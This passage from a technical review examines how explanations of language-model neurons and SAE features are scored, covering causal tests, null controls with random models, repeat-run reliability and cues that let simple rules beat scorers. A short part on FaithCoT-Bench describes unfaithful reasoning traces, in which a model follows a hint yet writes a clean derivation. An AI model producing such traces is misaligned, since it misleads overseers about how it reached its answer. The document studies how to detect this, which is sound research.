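Their input test measures precision on newly written texts and recall on existing ones. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent valid. Only 64 per cent of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of the words that activated it fitted the explanation, giving an F1-score of 0.56. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

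Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Fitting a threshold to each neuron, which would allow for a little background activity, raised the F1-score only to 0.60. Among the 300 explanations, the simulation score and the F1-score had a correlation of −0.1. This is weak evidence about explanations in general, because all 300 had high simulation scores, but it means that the simulation score could not be used to pick out the best of them.

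The causal test used interchange interventions, in which researchers run the model on one input while giving some neurons the activations they had on another. For example, they might run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give certain neurons their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer "2001". The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

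Huang and colleagues chose concepts such as numbers, places and verbs, and devised tasks that depend on them, such as naming a country's capital. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently OpenAI's explanations tied them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the highest-ranked ones. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons, and only the explanations about numbers did better.

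Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed the answer, which supports the defence that a model spreads a concept over many neurons, so no description of a single neuron could pass. However, the layers did contain fairly small groups of neurons that carried the concept, and the explanations failed to identify them. When Huang and colleagues ranked the same neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test inputs, swapping the highest-ranked ones worked much better. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

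A neuron can still have a role that these tasks don't involve. One labelled "numbers" might help the model format tables but have no part in converting miles to kilometres. Each failed task makes the explanation less credible, as Huang and colleagues put it, but no number of failures proves it wrong.

### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of a unit's inputs and effects in one framework, so a low score can show what is wrong with a description. Three of its four measures concern the unit's inputs.

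| Measure | What it compares | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on new texts written from the description and on ordinary texts | \|2 × AUC − 1\| |
| Responsiveness | Activations on existing texts that do and do not contain the concept | \|2 × AUC − 1\| |
| Purity | How far the strongest activations belong to the concept alone | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | How often the concept appears in the model's writing with and without the unit | (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀), or 0 if negative |

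Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds. To measure faithfulness, researchers multiply the unit's activation by several factors and have the model continue random texts. R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the unit is switched off, and Rₘₐₓ is the highest share at any setting. If travel appears in 2 per cent of continuations with the unit off and in 20 per cent at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.20 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02), or about 0.18.

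Comparing the measures can show what is wrong with a description. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Sentences about leather belts don't activate the feature, so the description scores low on clarity. It scores high on responsiveness and purity because the existing texts that activate the feature do contain the word.

Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions that another team had selected by simulation score for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10 per cent of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. This result, from a different model and different explanations, supports Huang and colleagues' findings.

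Faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons and reached about 0.17 for SAE features. A correct description can still score low, because a single neuron may have too little influence for any description to pass. In a comparison of methods on SAE features, descriptions based on the words a feature promotes scored 0.29, while those based on activating passages scored 0.21. At least some of the shortfall was therefore due to the descriptions.

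The faithfulness measure can score a unit too high or too low. It takes the best of several settings, so chance alone can give a small positive score to a unit with no effect. It can also miss a unit that suppresses a concept, because a concept that is already rare can't become much rarer. The measure also doesn't check whether the altered text still makes sense.

A language model, rather than a person, rates whether each text contains the concept. Puri and colleagues chose an affordable model by comparing the ratings of several with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 88.6 per cent of texts. But GPT-4o had rated about 85 per cent of the texts as not containing the concept, so a judge that always gave that rating would have agreed with it about 85 per cent of the time. On texts that GPT-4o rated as partly containing the concept, GPT-4o mini agreed only 45 per cent of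 the time.

### What agreement on plausibility shows about cause

Unlike these tests, the September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues uses an agent that describes how a feature's inputs and effects are connected, as well as the inputs and effects themselves. For example, one feature fires on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", which the agent describes as linking tourism to particular destinations. A language model rates this connection from 1 to 5 after reading both descriptions and the evidence for them.

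The two researchers rated this connection for 40 features. Their ratings correlated at about 0.8 with the model's. One researcher made the same pass-or-fail decision as the model for 38 features, and the other for 37. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, which tends to raise a correlation. Even so, the model could probably replace a researcher in judging whether a proposed connection makes sense.

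Liu and colleagues accurately describe the result as agreement about plausibility. The causal evidence comes from the interventions, which show that amplifying the tourism feature makes "Malibu" more likely. The human ratings add nothing to that evidence, and they don't show that the feature has this effect in ordinary use, without amplification. Researchers could test this by removing the feature from passages about tourism and measuring whether destination names become less likely.

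Another feature fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The agent found good evidence for both the input and the output description but no connection in meaning between them, so Liu and colleagues class the feature as a "break". Fifteen of the 215 features with two well-supported descriptions fell into this class. The effect on British forms is as real as the effect on destinations, and the cause might be a quirk of the training data. But the feature scores lower on a rating that requires a sensible connection, and having an agent revise its explanations until they pass encourages it to make one up.

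A separate experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions are useful. Liu and colleagues used them to choose features for steering a model towards 500 given concepts. The chosen features steered 23 per cent better than the unfiltered set, averaged across the different numbers of features they kept. The comparison is based on the steered text, so descriptions that merely sounded right would have done badly.

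### Words that people highlight as reasons

Researchers who explain a model's individual decisions have compared human labels with causal tests for longer. A common kind of explanation marks the words in a text that led the model to its answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had highlighted the words or sentences that support the correct answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. The annotators agreed well, with average kappas between 0.62 and 0.85.

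DeYoung and colleagues measure plausibility by how far a model's highlights overlap with the human ones. They treat faithfulness separately, by deleting words and running the model again. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use versions of the two measures that stay between 0 and 1:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words))

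sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone))

Here p is the probability of the answer the model chose for the full text. Highlights are comprehensive if removing them lowers p, and sufficient if p does not drop when they are the only input. Faithful highlights should score high on both.

Carton and colleagues then applied the measures to the human highlights. Many of the highlights did not score well, which suggests that they are not a sound standard for faithfulness.

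| Text | What people highlighted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release year, with an article about the album | The release date, without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment with two insults | One of the insults | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man "sits" on a couch, and a claim that he is "laying" down | Those two words | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| A harmless comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

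In the first two cases, people left out something that mattered. In the third, they were right about the text, but the model had not learned that the two words contradict each other. In the fourth, the model classed even an empty text as harmless, so an empty highlight looked sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much better the highlights do than an empty text:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty text) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

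For the harmless comment, the two sufficiency values are equal and the result is 0.

On five of the study's six datasets, the same highlights were also less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for a logistic regression or a random forest. Human highlights stay the same whichever model is tested, so they can't correctly describe how every model decides. They show which words support the answer for a human reader, which is useful for training a model to rely on good evidence and for checking whether it does.

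Deletion tests also have flaws. A text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the gaps themselves may change the model's output. Carton and colleagues partly address this by retraining models on the highlighted words alone. When a text contains two insults, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to the assumption in many such tests that each part of the input contributes independently.

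### Circuits as answer keys

Human knowledge is a better reference when it comes from experiments on the model. For example, Wang and colleagues established the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences by intervening on the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg's second step doesn't apply. But experts can miss components. If an automatic method finds a component that is not in the experts' circuit, either the method or the circuit could be wrong.

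*InterpBench* (2024) removes this doubt by building the circuit into the network. Its developers write an algorithm and assign each step to particular components. They then train the network so that swapping those components' activations between inputs changes its answer in the way the algorithm specifies, while the remaining components have no effect on the answer. The correct circuit is then known, though the networks are small and may be tidier than networks trained without these constraints.

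The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (2025), includes one of these networks alongside ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, it tests how well a circuit works when researchers disable the rest of the model. One measure scores circuits on how well they do the task, and another on how closely they match the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes. As in the loan example, a circuit that outperforms the model is not a faithful account of it. A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a particular variable inside a model, and SAE features did no better there than plain neurons.

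Researchers can disable the rest of a model by setting the other components to zero, to their average activation, or to the activations they had on a different input. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that circuit scores are very sensitive to such choices, even ones that seem minor.

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John". Researchers keep the circuit and set everything else to its average over similar sentences about two people and a gift. The gap is now 3.6 points, so the circuit seems to account for 90 per cent of the behaviour. When they use averages over ordinary web text instead, the gap falls to 1.2 points, or 30 per cent. It falls because the circuit now has to compute that the next word should be one of two names, information that the averages over similar sentences still carried.

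Both figures are correct, because each choice tests the circuit on a different task. Miller and colleagues conclude that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. If experts used one kind of ablation to confirm the circuit in a human answer key, an automatic method that uses another kind may find a different circuit and score lower.

### Testing the tests of faithfulness

Since causal tests can disagree, researchers have begun to check them on cases where they know which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such cases by editing the facts stored in a model. They then measure each test's "causal diagnosticity", which is how often it scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

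For example, researchers could edit two copies of a model so that one encodes that Lena, an invented woman, works in Paris, and the other encodes that she works in Rome. Both copies output "yes" when asked whether she works in Europe. The explanation "because she works in Paris" is faithful only for the first copy but equally plausible for both, so a score based only on plausibility can do no better than chance at identifying the copy for which it is faithful.

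Zaman and Srivastava compared measures for written explanations on four kinds of task, including fact-checking and counting objects. The results varied with the task and the model. The best measure overall replaces a model's written reasoning with meaningless filler and checks how much the answer changes. Measures that give a degree of faithfulness usually did better than yes-or-no ones, but were more sensitive to noise. The comparison relies on the edits to the models working as intended. If an edited model reaches its answer without using the new fact, the supposedly faithful explanation is false, and a good measure will score lower for rejecting it.

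*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses expert labels instead. Experts read more than 1,000 reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. They marked over 300 as unfaithful and identified the steps that showed this. The benchmark compares eleven automatic methods for detecting unfaithful traces.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies to these labels too. An expert can see when a trace concludes "12" but the model answers "15", or when a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. But if a model picks an answer because of a hint in the question and then writes a flawless derivation, the expert sees nothing wrong. A detector that misses the traces experts marked has a weakness, but it may still miss traces like this one even if it matches every label. Edited models could supply some of these traces, because researchers would know from the edit which fact the model should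 be using, however good the trace looks.

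## Null controls and repeat runs

Researchers can find some faults in a score without any human labels. In a null control, they build a case where a sound score should be low, and check that it is. In a repeat run, they change something that should not matter, such as which passages they sample, and check that the score stays the same. Agreement studies can miss both kinds of fault, because raters usually judge explanations of a trained model, and judge them only once.

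### Saliency maps of random networks

The best-known null controls in interpretability come from work on saliency maps, which highlight important pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map showing what a network has learned must change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. If the map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or random ones, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

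The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because it produced almost the same maps from random weights as from trained ones. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. People can easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of the answer "bird". In the face experiment by Biessmann and Refiano, guided backpropagation helped people most and the plain gradient helped them least, the reverse of what this null control would suggest.

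The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the bird was still visible in maps made with a method called integrated gradients. Those maps also still correlated with the originals if the sign of each pixel's value was ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately.

The result of a null control can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On such tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the answer, and both passed. A photograph of a single bird is a weaker test, because a correct map and an edge detector would both outline the bird. A failed null control therefore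 shows only that a method didn't respond to the change on the inputs tested.

### SAE features from random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAE features. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about places or deception, so if high scores were evidence of learned concepts, features from the random versions should score much lower.

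| Version of the model | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

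The noise control keeps the trained weights but gives a word such as "Nairobi" a different random input vector each time it appears. No feature can then respond consistently to the word, so an explanation should not help predict activations.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 random features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the noise control, the scores were close to chance, as expected. In the largest model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. Detection gave similar results. Only the smallest model had repeat runs with different random seeds, so small differences between versions of the larger models are uncertain.

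Fuzzing scores also did little to show when an SAE was poor. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 features per dimension of the model's activity instead of the usual 64, and with 4 features active at a time instead of the usual 32. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing the activity, but their features scored about as well.

According to Heap and colleagues, a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion, finding that automated scores did distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones. Model size could explain the difference, since the random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. The studies also used different models and SAEs, so size may not be the only reason.

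### Features tied to one token

Many features of the random models responded to a single word. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature's strongest examples all contained "trainers", and another's all contained "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how closely features were tied to particular tokens by their entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) × ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "Ohio" has an entropy of 0. If the invented place-name feature reaches 9 on "Nairobi", 8 on "Ohio" and 7 on "Lisbon", the shares are 0.375, 0.333 and 0.292, and the entropy is 1.09.

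In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy was high throughout the noise control, where features fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

Entropy and score are more informative together. In the random versions of the largest model, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have low scores. The trained model also had features with high entropy and high scores, which suggests that they responded to something different words had in common. The average score does not show this difference, because it counts a feature for "trainers" as much as one for a theme that many words can express.

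### Whether the score or its use is at fault

A defender of the scores can reply that the random models contained something real to explain. Most words are rare, and a random network still turns the same word into the same vector every time. The mathematics for one layer is simple. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few active features z out of many, each with its own direction in the matrix D. If a random layer multiplies x by W, the result is

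W × x = W × (D × z) = (W × D) × z

The same few features are still active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can recover them, and when it does, "the word 'trainers'" is a correct explanation and deserves a high score.

The noise control supports this reply, because scores fell to chance once the link between a word and its vector was gone. A chess study by Karvonen and colleagues also supports it, since SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way words are, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on.

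A competing explanation is that some of the structure SAEs find might come from the network's architecture rather than from language. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network can make its input look sparser, even if the input is plain noise. They leave open whether architecture or language has the larger effect. The low scores in the noise control suggest that sparse activity alone isn't enough for a high fuzzing score.

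The reply is convincing if a score is only meant to show whether people can understand when a feature fires. But anyone who accepts it must also accept that a high score is no evidence that the model learned the concept. A developer who reports a well-scored feature for deception may have found a feature for the word "deception", which an untrained model could also have. The evidence would be stronger if the feature fired on passages that describe a deception without using the word, and if a version of the model with random weights had no such feature.

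A high score also does not guarantee that the explanation of a single-token feature is right. One feature in the first layer of the trained model fired on names that begin with "Kre", such as "Kreber" and "Kregen". The generated explanation had a fuzzing score of 0.96, but it described prefixes or words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition, return or renewal.

### Randomising part of the SAE

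Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. Klotz and colleagues had used a fully random SAE as a baseline for their concept labels, but here most of the SAE could still learn. An SAE has two parts. Its encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder gives each feature a direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the model's activity. The study compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

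- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and the SAE learns only its decoder and the thresholds for firing.
- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions stay random, and the SAE learns only its encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

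GPT-4o-mini explained 200 random features from each SAE, then used each explanation to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. For BatchTopK, a common SAE design, the average score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. A detection score depends on when a feature fires, and the encoder of the soft-frozen SAE could still learn that. The frozen encoder is a better null control for detection, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Those high scores are consistent with the finding that even random directions can pick out recognisable patterns in language.

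The soft-frozen decoder is also less restricted than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it, so training can bring it to a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activity space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training therefore has room to produce a partial match, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of matching a given true feature closely.

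The study also included tests that need no written explanation. One uses the single most informative feature to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and guessing scores 0.50. Another edits features to change one fact without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs.

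| SAE | Variance of the activity explained | Recognising a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. When Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match it, they are comparing it with the best baseline on each test. Across two designs and three model layers, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on recognising concepts and editing facts. The detection scores came from a single run, so there is no significance test for them.

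The editing test could hardly have shown a difference on two of the three layers, because even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, since the score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The experiment with artificial data is more persuasive, because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. The experiment didn't include written explanations, so it can't show whether an automated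 score would have exposed the failure.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each test separately. The same practice would be useful for detection scores, if readers give most weight to the comparison with the frozen encoder.

### Scoring the same features again

Null controls can reveal systematic errors, but researchers must repeat a measurement to detect random error. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features from SAEs on two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which is one of the measures in *FADE*. They changed one part of the procedure at a time, using four text corpora, five random draws of passages, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each explanation. For each draw, they picked 10 of the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly.

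Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance among repeated scores of the same feature is 0.03, the ICC is 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25. An estimate can fall slightly below zero if the features' average scores differ less than noise alone would predict. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

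| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores changed little when only the explanation's wording changed, so they depended mostly on its meaning. The same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the results look more stable. Scores varied far more when the passages changed. For one feature, all five draws of passages led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Comparing the explanations for similarity would not have revealed this variation.

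Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, although it had agreed best with people in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The test may have worked badly here. Average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. When almost every feature scores near chance, the differences between features are mostly noise.

van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. For simulation, the overlap was no greater than chance, which means that two lists of ten usually shared one feature or none. The overlap for detection and purity was about one to two times chance. Fuzzing did best, but its lists still shared only two or three features. After rewording, by contrast, about nine of the ten best features by detection stayed the same. A researcher who picks the ten clearest features for closer study could therefore end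 up with an almost entirely different ten after another draw.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on different texts. The explainer described one feature as being about bacteria and infection on general text and about computer viruses on program code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, so both descriptions may capture parts of a broader concept. Another feature scored 0.81 on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, where the explainer also described it differently. That drop could reflect specialisation, noise or both.

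van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't explain the instability between the Pile and C4, since both consist of general web text. But the Pile also contains scientific papers and program code, so the two are less alike than this suggests. The results for different draws are cleaner evidence of noise, because the corpus stayed the same.

### A shift that affected every feature

To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues modelled each score as an overall average plus separate effects for the feature, the corpus, the draw, the explainer, the wording and the SAE design. A source's share is its variance divided by the total. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 per cent, the corpus for 38, the explainer for 5, the wording for 4 and the SAE design for 2. The SAE design's largest share was 15 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus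 accounted for 46. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages, but the design's share is small there too.

This doesn't by itself make comparisons of SAE designs meaningless, because they use averages over many features. If the errors were independent, with about 240 features and a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, the average simulation score should vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw. The actual averages varied far more:

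| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages rose and fell together in two unrelated models, which is very unlikely to be chance. Something in the set-up probably affected all features in the same draw. A fixed random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages. This is a large exception to the description by van der Ben and colleagues of average scores as stable across most conditions.

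The version of the ICC that the study used for draws counts a shift shared by all features as variation within each feature, so the shift lowers the ICC and increases the share of variance assigned to the draw. Some of what looks like chance variation between draws of passages may therefore come from a fault in the procedure. The overlap between top-ten lists is better evidence that the rankings were unstable, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the lists unchanged.

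For readers who compare SAEs across papers, a shared shift is worse than independent noise because averaging over more features doesn't cancel it out. The average simulation scores of the three SAE designs on Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, while changing the draw moved the average by 0.65. Testing all designs on the same draw would remove much of this risk, but it would remain when comparing scores from different papers.

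### Why reliability limits validity

By Spearman's formula, a score's correlation with even error-free human labels cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. An ICC of 0.75 limits the correlation to 0.87, and an ICC of 0.50 limits it to 0.71. For detection, the ICCs between draws were 0.18 and 0.07, which give limits of 0.42 and 0.27.

These limits seem to conflict with the study by Paulo and colleagues, in which detection correlated at 0.59 with human ratings and fuzzing at 0.69. Those correlations would require reliabilities of at least 0.35 and 0.48, though these minimums are rough because the study had only 81 explanations. The results probably conflict because the tests differed. Paulo and colleagues normally used 200 passages per explanation for detection. Van der Ben and colleagues used 20, so a single answer moved a score by 0.05, and they also drew new passages for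 the explainer each time, which changed the explanation. Reliability thus depends on the whole procedure, and a long test's good correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a short test will correlate as well.

van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat a test with several draws before they interpret its results. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap of top-ranked features below twice chance, as a warning. Averaging the draws can then improve the score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75, and fuzzing would need 6 and 16. For simulation and purity, whose ICCs between draws were about zero, the formula gives no number of draws that would be enough.

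## How a score can rise without a better explanation

Repeating a test cannot expose a fault that raises the score every time. Sometimes the test items reveal the answer, so a scorer could do well without reading the explanation. Researchers can also adjust a scoring method until it fits one set of human labels, or train explainers and even networks to get high scores.

### Counting the marked words

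In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen scored fuzzing items with simple rules that used neither the explanation nor the text. The main set came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of SAE features and their scoring results. It contained 1,001 scoring runs covering 500 random features of an SAE on the small language model GPT-2. In a typical run, a language model judged 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't, each with some words marked.

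The program that builds the items marks the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the passage's maximum. The other passages have no activations, so it marks a fixed number of tokens, n, in each. It sets n to the average number of active tokens per activating passage, including weakly active ones, rounded up.

Suppose the invented place-name feature has an activation of 9 on "Nairobi", 2 on "Kenyan" and 1 on "airport" in one passage. The threshold is 2.7, so only "Nairobi" gets a mark. But three tokens are active, and if that is typical, every non-activating passage gets three marks. Anyone who notices the pattern can answer "yes" for passages with one mark and "no" for those with three, without knowing what the feature responds to. In the real runs, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others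 had 3.6.

Chen's main rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored.

The rule has one advantage over a scorer because it is given n, so Chen tried three rules that use only the marks. The table gives balanced accuracy for GPT-2 and for 27 runs on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B.

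| Rule or scorer | GPT-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| "No" if the passage has exactly n marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the run's largest number | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| "Yes" if its number of marks is not the run's most common one | 0.173 | 0.442 |
| Stored language models | 0.838 | 0.794 |

The fourth rule does worse than guessing because most passages activate the feature, so the most common number of marks usually belongs to activating passages. Two of the rules that don't need n still beat the language models on GPT-2. Chen found these two after seeing the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 new features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913 against 0.844 for the models. On Gemma, neither rule clearly beats the models.

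Neuronpedia doesn't store which words had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the public code. The same code reproduced the order of the items in all 2,030 stored runs. This is good evidence for the reconstruction, although it is unclear exactly which version of the code the website used.

### Position and order

Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of activating passages. For simulation, a rule that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others gets an average correlation of 0.732. For fuzzing, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Part of that accuracy arises because the program reuses the same random seed and so marks the same positions in non-activating passages. With random positions, the rule's balanced accuracy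 would be 0.880.

The cue disappears when the passages are not centred. The Gemma runs use 127-token passages in which the strongest activation can fall anywhere, and the equivalent of the ninth-token rule scores 0.552 on them. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' released code doesn't centre passages by default either, but it always marks one particular position in non-activating passages, and a rule that looks only at that position scores 0.978.

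OpenAI's simulation data have a different cue, the order of the passages. For each neuron, the published file lists the five passages with the strongest activations first and the random ones after them. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. Over 400 neurons, this gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the file, so it could not have used this cue. The comparison shows how far a simulation score can rise when a scorer only separates strong passages from random ones, without identifying which words activate the neuron.

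A simulation score splits exactly into a part for words and a part for passages:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's own average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of variance in real activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer predicted each passage's correct average for every token in that passage, the first part would be 0 and the score would be η. On OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288.

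An explanation such as "travel" can fairly earn credit for recognising the right passages, because it names what they are about. But the score misleads readers who take it as evidence that the explanation identifies particular words. For example, Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and found that it scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on the 400 neurons. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part separately.

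### Whether the scorers used the cues

A rule can exploit a cue that a language model ignores. To test for this, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one, so that the number and position of the marks no longer distinguished the two kinds of passage. The count rule's result fell from 0.969 to 0.499. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main models behind the stored scores, changed by only −0.001 (95 per cent interval −0.005 to 0.003). A second model, Gemma 3 27B, did slightly better without the cues, although a quarter of its responses were unusable.

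Some evidence suggests that another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the position cue. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate dropped by less than four points on the same passages, which suggests that Gemini's drop was not simply due to their being harder to judge. Google has since retired that Gemini model, so Chen could not test it on the corrected items.

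For simulation, Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on 64-token passages cut at random positions. When Chen varied length and centring separately, shorter passages raised the score by 0.084, while centring, which seems the obvious cause of the gap, lowered it by 0.006. A gap between two sets of items can therefore come from something other than the cue researchers were looking for.

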